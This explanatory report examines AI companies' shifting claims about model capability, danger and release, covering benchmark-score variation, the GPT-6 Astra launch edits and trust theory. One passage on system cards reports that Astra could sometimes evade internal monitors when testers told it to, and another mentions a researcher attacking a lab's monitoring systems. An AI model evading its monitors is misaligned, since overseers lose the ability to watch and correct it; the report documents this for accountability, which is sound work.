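# How AI companies' changing claims about capability, danger and release affect trust

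## What do AI companies say about a new model, and what counts as a reversal?

Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, release new AI models several times a year. With each release, the company makes claims about how well the model performs, how much harm it could do, and who may use it and when. Customers choose products based on these claims, and governments and security teams use them to decide how worried to be. The claims also change. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would hold back the full version of its text generator GPT-2, then released it later that year. In 2026 Anthropic restricted one model as too dangerous for general use, then sold a model of the same class to the public two months later. That year OpenAI also changed some of GPT-6 Astra's scores during the launch.

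A reversal is a later statement or act that conflicts, or appears to conflict, with what the company said before. The definition includes apparent conflicts because many disputes over reversals are about whether the two statements conflict. For example, "this model is too dangerous to release" and a later "this model is now available" contradict each other only if the model, its safeguards and its users haven't changed. To judge that, a reader needs to know exactly what the company said and where.

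### What a company publishes at a launch

The most visible thing a company says about a new model is its announcement, a web page that pairs a few headline claims with a table of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score and compare models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page from September 2026, opens by calling the model the "most intelligent and aligned" in the world (an aligned model is one that does what its developers and users intend). Further down, in OpenAI's own table, Astra scores 61.2 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an outside testing firm, below the 65.7 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra leads Fable 5.1 in most other rows, so OpenAI has an argument for its headline, but someone who read only the headline would not know that the claim is open to dispute.

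Anthropic's tables need the same care. Its product page *Claude Fable 5.2* includes two cybersecurity figures in the Fable 5.2 column that belong to Mythos 5.2, a related model whose advanced cyber abilities Anthropic opens only to security teams that apply. One of those rows lists 76.3% for Anthropic and 61% for an OpenAI model, but Anthropic discloses in a footnote that the two scores come from different sets of tasks.

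A system card is the document in which a company reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview ran to 244 pages, according to University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, even though Anthropic had decided not to release the model to the public. Cards also contain bad news. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to try. The card also has a dated change log, where OpenAI notes, for instance, that it corrected some health scores after a misconfigured test. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a 2026 analysis of cards from four companies, offers a sensible standard for these documents, which is whether an outsider can follow the steps from a test result to a safety claim, from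 the claim to a safeguard, and from the safeguard to the risk that remains.

Companies have not always published system cards on time. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it was not a "frontier" model, and Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out weeks after the model did, as Fortune (2025) reported. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, now requires developers of the most capable models to publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, no later than launch. Large developers must also summarize how they assessed catastrophic risk, what they found, and how far they involved outside evaluators. New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subject, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

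The safety framework behind the card is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. METR, which evaluates AI models for severe risks, found twelve companies with such a policy in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before deploying it. The Critical threshold, the highest, covers capabilities that create an unprecedented kind of threat, and it requires safeguards while the model is still in development. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so.

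In METR's count, which predates several rewrites in 2026, nine of the twelve companies' frameworks set conditions for stopping a deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve companies reserved the right to update their frameworks, so a rewrite does not by itself break a promise. Whether it counts as a reversal depends on what the company removed and why. California now requires large developers to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

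Finally, the access terms set out who can use the model, at what price and with which restrictions. Companies often choose a staged release, giving access in steps by model size, user group or permitted use. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described one such arrangement in September 2026, with Claude Fable 5.1 open to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity. Public access can also be partial. When Anthropic's safeguards flag a question to Fable 5.2 about biology or hacking, a less capable model usually answers. Because of this fallback, a customer may not get the model named on the product.

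### Three kinds of statement, and who can check them

These documents include claims about what the model can do, how dangerous it is, and what the company will do about release dates, pauses and safeguards. Outsiders can check some of these claims much more fully than others.

Claims about capability are the easiest to test once the model is out, because any customer can try it and independent testers can rerun public benchmarks. On launch day, when the press coverage appears, hardly anyone outside the company and its early partners can do either. Even after release, outsiders cannot rerun some of the tests companies report, such as OpenAI's "Internal Design Tasks" and "Internal Database Migration Tasks", because they don't have the tasks. OpenAI also notes that it tested its models in a research environment or through its developer interface, and that ChatGPT may behave slightly differently.

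Claims about danger are much harder to check. To find out whether a model can break into a well-defended browser, a tester needs the version without safeguards, rare expertise and the company's permission. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which supply the access. Despite this dependence, METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. But a company can decline to invite anyone. Even full access would leave another problem. If a warning leads defenders to repair their software in time, no attack follows, and the outcome looks the same as if the company had exaggerated.

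Nobody can verify a company's statement about its future conduct on the day the company makes it, but people can often check later whether the company did what it said by the date it gave. Conditional promises are harder to check. A company can secretly break a promise such as "We will pause if a model crosses this line before our safeguards are ready", because the people who know whether the model crossed the line work for the company. California prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks, though it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It lets developers decide where to set the line.

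When a company calls a model too dangerous to release, it is describing the model's capability, estimating its danger and announcing a decision about release in one sentence. If the company later releases the model, critics may think it has retracted its estimate of the danger when it has changed only its decision.

### Motives to exaggerate danger and to play it down

Companies are mostly tempted to overstate what a new model can do. Chan, a researcher who works on model evaluations, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o in the July 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* OpenAI advertised a score of 88.7% on a broad academic benchmark, but it had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step and compared it with rival models that had not been prompted that way. On equal terms, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Chan does not think such claims are necessarily deliberate deception, partly because measuring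 a model's performance is difficult even for its makers.

Claims about danger are different, because a company can gain from either overstating or understating it. A warning that a model can break into hardened systems also advertises the model's power. It supports the company's reputation for responsibility, and may help the case for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. A warning may still be true even if the company benefits from it. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a commentary on the business side of Anthropic's caution, accepts that the careful rollout of Mythos and Fable was justified.

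But a company that admits its model is dangerous may have to delay the product under its own framework, and the admission attracts regulators and bad headlines. When Anthropic published unflattering test results for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Fortune suggested that the reaction might lead other companies to disclose less.

Chan gives an example of how a company can play down danger. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon. Students with access to the model did better on three stages, and experts did better on all five. OpenAI treated the stages as separate hypotheses, applied the usual statistical correction for testing several things at once, and reported no significant effect. Chan objects that an attacker has to complete all five stages, so the combined improvement is what matters, and it was statistically significant. OpenAI's correction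 is standard for separate hypotheses, so whether it was right to report no significant effect depends on whether the stages should be treated as separate.

California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk (such as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people) covers exaggeration as well as understatement. It may also lead a cautious legal department to conclude that, outside the required reports, it is safest to say nothing about danger.

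### Four explanations for a changed statement

A company can benefit from revising a claim in either direction, so the direction seldom shows why the company made the change. It helps to distinguish four explanations, each of which predicts something an outsider could look for.

If *new evidence* led the company to change its statement, there should be a test result, an incident or an outside finding dated between the old statement and the new one. The company should be able to publish that evidence or, if publishing it would help attackers, show it to an independent evaluator. People with no stake should also find it persuasive. Over many cases, some of the revisions should hurt the company.

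*Changed conditions* are different because the old statement remains true of the old situation. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* reports a claim of this type: Anthropic presented the model as a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use". An outsider would look for the added safeguard, tests of how well it works, and a company that still says the model would be dangerous without it. If the company drops the original warning, the safeguard is probably not the only reason its position changed.

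An *error* has an identifiable cause, such as a wrong setting or a mislabelled column. The correction should change every result the fault affected and no others, and anyone who repeats the work properly should get the new figure. Honest mistakes also make a company's products look worse in some cases and better in others. If nearly all of them had flattered its products, readers would start to wonder how hard the company had looked for mistakes.

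*Self-interest* is the hardest to establish, since no company gives it as the reason. The indirect signs are a revision that closely follows a rival's launch or a drop in sales, an official reason that arrives late or keeps changing, or a failure to revise when equally good evidence pointed the other way. A benefit to the company is weak evidence by itself. Almost every release earns money, so that test would count almost every release after a delay as self-interested.

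More than one explanation can be true. A company may build a real safeguard and still pick the launch date with a competitor in mind. It then helps to ask how much of the change the stated reason explains, and whether the company would have done the same thing at the same time with nothing to gain. The same questions apply to critics who change their accusations as facts come in, because critics also have audiences and interests.

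### Trust, cheap talk and costly signals

Trust is what people believe about a company, while trustworthiness is whether the company's conduct warrants that belief. Surveys and experiments measure trust, but judging trustworthiness requires comparing a company's statements with what happened afterwards. The two can easily differ. For example, a company that quietly leaves its mistakes uncorrected may be trusted more than one that publishes a change log, even though the change log is a better reason for trust.

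Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that the new roof will not leak. The homeowner learns little from this, because an incompetent roofer would say the same thing. Economists call this kind of statement cheap talk because it costs the speaker nothing, whether it is true or false. Now suppose the roofer signs a contract to repair any leak for free for ten years. An incompetent roofer would go broke on the repairs, so the contract is a costly signal, an act that would be too expensive for a speaker who did not mean it.

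Scholars of international relations have long studied costly signals. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts the costs into four types. A government can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, bear a cost at the outset that it can't recover, bear a cost in instalments, or bear a cost up front that it can later recover. In Quek's experiments, all four types made a signal more believable when the cost was high, but only the recoverable type did so when the cost was low.

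*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four types to AI. The report is now dated, since its main examples were GPT-4 and the first Claude. CSET judged that Anthropic had sent a costly signal by holding Claude back until another company had released a similarly capable product, because the delay cost it revenue. It considered OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 a less effective signal of commitment to safety, because the earlier release of ChatGPT had set off a rush among competitors that overshadowed it. These judgments call for some caution, because Helen Toner, one of the report's three authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and because CSET inferred Anthropic's motive from the delay itself, though a young company might also delay a product for technical or commercial reasons.

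A costly signal can also become less reliable over time. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that the standard theory assumes the sender's aims stay fixed, while in reality the people in charge are replaced or change their minds. They are writing about states, but companies also acquire new investors, new executives and stronger rivals, and a commitment is worth little if the company can later rewrite it. Patell and Guest add that a cost that looks heavy today may look trivial beside what the sender later stands to gain. A public promise, moreover, binds a company only if some audience notices the breach and punishes it with lost business or stricter rules.

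## Why can one model have several different benchmark scores?

Benchmark scores are among the most precise claims in a launch announcement, but two scores for the same model on the same benchmark can be far apart without either being wrong. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind a well-known series of puzzle tests for AI, includes twelve scores for Astra on a single benchmark. They range from 17.5% to 99.9%, and ARC Prize varied only the harness and the reasoning effort.

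A model's benchmark score depends on the test conditions. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) quotes Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI. Chen lists the checkpoint, the configuration (including how much time and computation the model may use), the harness and the grading, and says all of them are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. Scores also depend on the number of attempts, the version of the test and luck.

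### Checkpoint and reasoning effort

A developer saves many checkpoints of a model while training it, and may then tune some of them for particular purposes. Two versions can therefore share a name and behave quite differently. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and advertised a score that put it second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score came from what Meta's announcement called an "experimental chat version", which the public could not download. When LMArena later ranked the released version, it came 32nd.

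Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants, and it denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. Forlini recounts that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the benchmark results. Meta described the version it submitted accurately, and a careful reader could have noticed the description. But Meta knew which version it had submitted, so this was not an error, and most people would have assumed that the ranking applied to the model they could download.

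Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much computation a model uses before it answers. More effort usually means a higher score, a longer wait and a higher cost. For each benchmark, OpenAI reported the highest score Astra achieved at any effort setting, and disclosed this below the table. The best setting can differ between benchmarks, so a customer who uses only one might not be able to reproduce all the scores. Picking the highest of several scores also favours lucky runs, which inflates the result slightly.

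The best-known example of a score that depended on the amount of computation used is that of o3, an older OpenAI model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems on which no other model had passed 2%, and said it had used aggressive computation settings. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that had built FrontierMath with OpenAI's funding, tested the public version and got about 10%.

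An OpenAI employee said the company had optimized the released model for speed and everyday use, so its scores might differ from December's. Epoch AI thought OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computation, and Epoch's own test used a newer, larger set of problems. The extra computation probably explains much of the drop, though nobody outside OpenAI could say how much. OpenAI had stated its settings, but customers who took the December announcement as a preview of the product still had some reason to feel misled.

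### Harness, attempts, grading and test version

A language model takes in text or images and produces text. Software called a harness connects it to the task by sending it each new screen or result and carrying out the actions it chooses. The harness also controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see, and may impose other limits. One of OpenAI's tests of Astra gives a model up to 300 turns to write working attacks on recent flaws in the Chrome browser. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 5.5%, but OpenAI explains in a footnote that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings "when hitting fewer limits". Astra scored 39.0%, which is about seven times Sol's lower score and a little over three times its higher one.

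A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol had had a 55.9% chance on every attempt at every task, it would have solved about 96% within four. Its actual score was much lower, so it probably couldn't solve most of the tasks it failed the first time. A four-attempt score is useful if someone can easily check the answers and discard the wrong ones, as programmers can often do with automatic tests. The single-attempt score is more relevant to a customer who gets one answer and has to act on it.

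Multiple-choice tests are easy to grade, but for longer answers companies often use another model as the grader. The same answer may then get a different score from a different grader, or from the same grader on a second reading. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to grade both its own models and Anthropic's on HealthBench Professional, a test about health care. This sounds like a conflict of interest, though OpenAI says it followed the benchmark's intended procedure. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer, OpenAI used Claude Opus 5 instead. The 58.1% reported for Fable 5.1 therefore includes some of Opus 5's answers, although a customer might well have received the same mixture.

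Benchmarks also come in several versions, because people remove tasks, add new ones or fix mistakes. On BenchCAD, a design benchmark, the Claude scores in OpenAI's table reflect three modifications that Anthropic described in a system card. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI gave Claude's score under the official settings and left out Anthropic's results with modified tasks and grading. The table discloses these differences only in its footnotes.

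### Chance

If testers could hold all these conditions fixed, scores would still vary, because a model may get a question right on one occasion and wrong on another, and because a different sample of equally hard questions might suit it better or worse. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays from the model's true success rate through luck alone. For a test of *n* questions, each simply right or wrong, on which the model gets a share *p* right, the formula is

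√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. The standard error of that score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The model's true success rate is probably within two standard errors of the score, between 72% and 88%, so a rival that scores 84% on the same test may be no better. Quadrupling the number of questions to 400 would halve the standard error to 2 points.

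Some of the benchmarks in launch announcements are much smaller than that. OpenAI's Chrome test has only 20 vulnerabilities, so Astra's score of 39.0% has a standard error of about 11 points. This estimate is rough because OpenAI must have averaged several attempts or given partial credit (39.0% of 20 is not a whole number), and averaging would reduce the error somewhat. Astra's lead over Sol is probably too large to be due to chance, though a ten-point lead on the same test could easily be.

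When Forlini asked why some of Astra's scores changed during the launch, OpenAI said that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points" depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. Only the variation between runs is random. The company chooses the checkpoint and the harness, and these choices can move a score by far more than a few points.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Each ARC-AGI-3 task is a turn-based puzzle game without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize says people can solve all the games. A model's score depends on both how many games it wins and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) includes an estimate that the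 average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. These were the scores, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
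| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, so every company's model gets the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes it writes, but it loses its private reasoning after each action. According to OpenAI's July 2026 description of the official harness, the oldest messages also disappear once the record of the game passes 175,000 characters.

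ARC Prize uses the provider's harness to measure how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed. For Astra, this harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, summarizing older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. Astra therefore doesn't have to work out the game again at every turn. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) in the provider's harness.

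The harness affected the score more than the reasoning effort did. With reasoning set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness, 34 points above its best result in the standard one. A model with its reasoning turned off should have little private reasoning to preserve, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses may account for more of the gap than the usual explanation implies. ARC Prize did not test preserved reasoning and compaction separately.

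Oddly, Astra also scored higher in the standard harness with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning (17.5%). This may be because a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the standard harness keeps. The difference could also be chance, since ARC Prize reports only one run at each setting. Reporting single runs is understandable given the price, since every Astra run cost more than the $10,000 cap in ARC Prize's testing policy.

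### Comparing Astra with its predecessor

In its launch table, OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a footnote to Astra's score, OpenAI says that it used its own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance", and that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The footnote does not mention that Sol's score came from the standard harness.

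*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump. TNW also admits that its own launch coverage reported 99.9% and 7.8% without a caveat.

A comparison in OpenAI's own harness would have made the improvement look even smaller. In July, OpenAI reported that Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. The comparison with Astra is only approximate, because the 7.8% and 99.9% scores come from a different set of games, which ARC Prize does not publish. But Astra scored thirteen times as high as Sol in OpenAI's table, eight times as high in the standard harness, and perhaps two and a half times as high in OpenAI's harness. Astra is clearly much better on any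 of these measures. OpenAI published the pairing that makes the improvement look largest five weeks after it explained in detail how much the harness mattered, so it almost certainly knew about the problem.

Others have mixed their numbers too. In covering the July experiment, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the unpublished ones. ARC Prize's *Results* page, which gives one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model, lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, the same mismatch as in OpenAI's table.

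The claim that Astra had matched people also depends on the harness. OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, who said Astra had surpassed the human baseline on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Excluding those who gave up makes Astra's result more impressive, if anything. But Astra achieved that result in the provider's harness, and neither the quotation nor the summary at the top of ARC Prize's report includes this condition.

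### The "AGI era"

At a briefing for reporters on Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether Astra could mark AGI's arrival, he said "I think it might be about this model", and he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

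TNW wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. Axios' account does not connect Brockman's remarks to ARC-AGI-3, so TNW may have given the benchmark too large a role. The remarks still carry little weight, because they express a personal belief without stating a test that could prove it wrong.

ARC Prize reserves the term AGI for a system that can learn every human skill as efficiently as people do. It called Astra a "step-function change" in what the best models can do, but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reported. ARC Prize reasons that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is far more open-ended. It had also said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard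 after Astra's result. ARC Prize has some interest in the answer, since it is already developing ARC-AGI-4 and needs something left to test, but it could also have drawn a great deal of attention by announcing that its benchmark had detected AGI.

### The case for each harness

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, with only the notes it chooses to keep. It also wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of the engineers who built the harness, the software around the model. The Decoder reported that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The engineers had apparently solved the first game themselves and built their solution into the harness.

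OpenAI's harness uses retained reasoning and compaction, neither of which contains any knowledge of the games. Any developer can turn them on, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex already use them. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so the standard harness tests them in conditions its customers rarely encounter. TNW objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. That seems too harsh, because anyone who pays for the model can use the same features.

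François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, accepted much of OpenAI's argument in July. He said that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, are off limits. But he considered general-purpose settings fair if they are available to everyone who uses the API, the interface through which developers connect their software to a model. The Decoder took this as a concession that ARC Prize's score for Sol had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. It was also disputed whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features the Claude API already offered, which would mean the standard harness was not entirely neutral.

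Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when each company's model runs with different settings. If one company has better memory features than another, its score reflects those features as well as the model. He considered this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

A harness can also give a model extra tools. ARC Prize tried Astra in an outside harness, PRO-LONG, that lets the model write and run its own code. In a maze game, Astra wrote three small programs to find its way, handle combat and predict where the patrols would move. The people in ARC Prize's human tests had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its software. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5, which has an official score of 30.2%, cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia.

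After the Astra tests, ARC Prize decided to report labeled results from both the standard harness and the provider's on its leaderboard. In the newest results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the provider's harness and 70.3% in the standard one, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). ARC Prize's results overview lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably from the provider's harness. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore each truthfully advertise a lead, OpenAI in the provider's harness and Anthropic in the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an even larger gap than Astra, with 97.5% in the provider's harness and 49.8% in the standard one.

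Customers who plan to use a company's own tools will learn more from scores produced with that company's harness, while people comparing models across companies should at least start with the standard harness. OpenAI could have served both groups in September by adding a row to its table.

### Do companies inflate their scores?

Llama 4, o3 and Astra are famous because people argued about them, so they are weak evidence of how reliable companies' scores usually are. Epoch AI made a broader comparison using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It tested one leading model from each of eight developers and found no statistically significant difference between its own result and the published score for any of them. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. For Llama 4 Maverick, Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch AI measured 67%, so Meta does not seem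 to have exaggerated this score by much, whatever it did with the LMArena ranking.

Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare, but its check could have detected only large overstatements. Its standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a published score had to differ from its own by roughly 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven scores that came from the developers themselves, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven were 1.1 points higher on average. A difference that small could be due to chance, but it could also result from a slight tendency to report the better run.

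GPQA Diamond also gives a company few ways to influence its score. The questions are multiple-choice, so grading is simple, and the model needs no tools or memory of earlier turns. Epoch AI's result is good evidence that companies were not making numbers up, but it is much weaker evidence about tests such as ARC-AGI-3, in which a model works through a long task and the harness can add 37 points.

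A company that reports every score accurately can still choose which benchmarks to show. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that eleven developers released in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most frequently highlighted benchmark, a mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, so a customer who wanted to compare two models often had few shared benchmarks to use.

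Developers also disagreed about what the same benchmark measured. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues examined presented it that way. Others presented it as a test of reasoning, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks it had created. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use highlighted benchmarks less as standard measurements than as flexible ways to tell a story of progress.

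The study covered only the results companies highlighted, so its numbers don't prove that companies hid bad ones. It also excluded system cards, where companies often report more. Some of the fragmentation has innocent causes. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025, and those released late in the year had little time to spread. Developers also drop old tests once every model does well on them, and a company that sells a coding model will naturally highlight coding.

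Baack and colleagues also found that evidence of faults in a benchmark did little to reduce its popularity. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, had official answers that conflicted directly with published research. More than 60% of the test's appearances in that year's announcements came after this report. OpenAI still included the test in Astra's launch table in September 2026, even though Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

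## What happened when OpenAI changed GPT-6 Astra's scores during its launch?

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, withdrew it, and put it back with different scores. By September 5 it had changed several of them again. OpenAI did not note these changes on the page. They came to light because the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that saves copies of web pages, stored the post repeatedly that afternoon, and Forlini compared the copies for Fortune.

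### Publication and withdrawal

OpenAI planned to publish its blog post at 2 p.m. Eastern time and did so shortly afterwards. The Internet Archive saved its first copy at 2:23 and its fifth at 3:11. OpenAI's X account posted the link at 3:32, but readers who followed it got an error message. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the link again at 3:50 and wrote, "We hit a little snag getting the blog post deployed." The error persisted for a while, but the page loaded when Fortune checked about an hour later. The sixth archived copy, saved at 5:20, had new figures for five benchmarks.

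OpenAI gave Fortune three explanations for the interruption. It first blamed a bug in its website's content management system, then an internet outage. Finally, it acknowledged that it had retracted the post and said it could not disclose why, but that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark scores.

OpenAI attributed the score changes to accidents in its first two explanations and to a decision in its third. The first two were not necessarily lies, since OpenAI's press staff may have passed on a colleague's guess during a hectic launch. But an outsider who has just watched a company drop two explanations has little reason to accept a third that nobody can check.

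The timing doesn't show whether OpenAI withdrew the post to change the scores. The new scores first appeared after the withdrawal, which fits that explanation. But if that was the reason, OpenAI would presumably have made sure of the numbers before republishing, and it was still changing them a day later.

### Which scores changed

These are the changes Forlini found in the published post. The last column gives the scores in a copy of OpenAI's post from September 5.

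| Model and benchmark | First version | Later on September 3 and 4 | September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4%, then 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5%, then 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent Chrome flaws (ExploitBench, June–August 2026) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
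| Astra, coding (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Four of the eight initial changes in the table made Astra look better beside the other models. Astra's hallucination and coding scores improved, and Fable 5.1 and Sol lost points in mathematics. The other four made Astra's lead smaller, because Sol improved on two tests and the two Claude models improved on HealthBench. The table therefore doesn't really support TNW's conclusion that the pattern "runs mostly one way", in OpenAI's favor.

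TNW has a better case if the size and prominence of the changes matter more than their number. The largest change lowered Fable 5.1's mathematics score by almost ten points, and OpenAI had emphasized mathematics in the post's opening paragraph. The change also reversed the order of two models below Astra. Fable 5.1 led Sol by about five points in the first version but trailed it by 2.5 points in the republished version.

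However, OpenAI undid most of these changes. Three of the five benchmarks ended where they had started, and the only lasting changes were an extra 0.2 points for Astra in coding and 1.5 and 1.9 points for Anthropic's models in health. If OpenAI was trying to favor Astra, the changes that remained two days later did little to help it. OpenAI may have restored the old scores because Fortune was asking about them. It had restored the hallucination rates by the time Forlini's article appeared on the evening of September 4, and it restored Fable 5.1's mathematics score and Sol's Chrome score afterwards.

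### A different row for ARC-AGI-3

Before publishing its launch post, OpenAI sent journalists a draft in which Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The published score was 99.9%. Forlini reports it as 99.99%, but it is 99.9% in both OpenAI's and ARC Prize's tables. Some press coverage kept the draft's figure. In a launch-day thread on the forum Hacker News, one reader linked to a VentureBeat article with the 98.6% score, and another replied that OpenAI's post had 99.9%.

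An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company always checks its scores before publication, so "adjustments between draft and final version are normal". This adjustment has a plausible explanation. With the provider's harness, ARC Prize measured 98.6% at the "max" effort setting and 99.9% at "high", a lower setting. OpenAI says it reports the highest score at any effort setting. Whoever wrote the draft may have assumed that "max" would give the highest score, and a colleague may then have switched to the "high" result. This is an inference from the matching numbers, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

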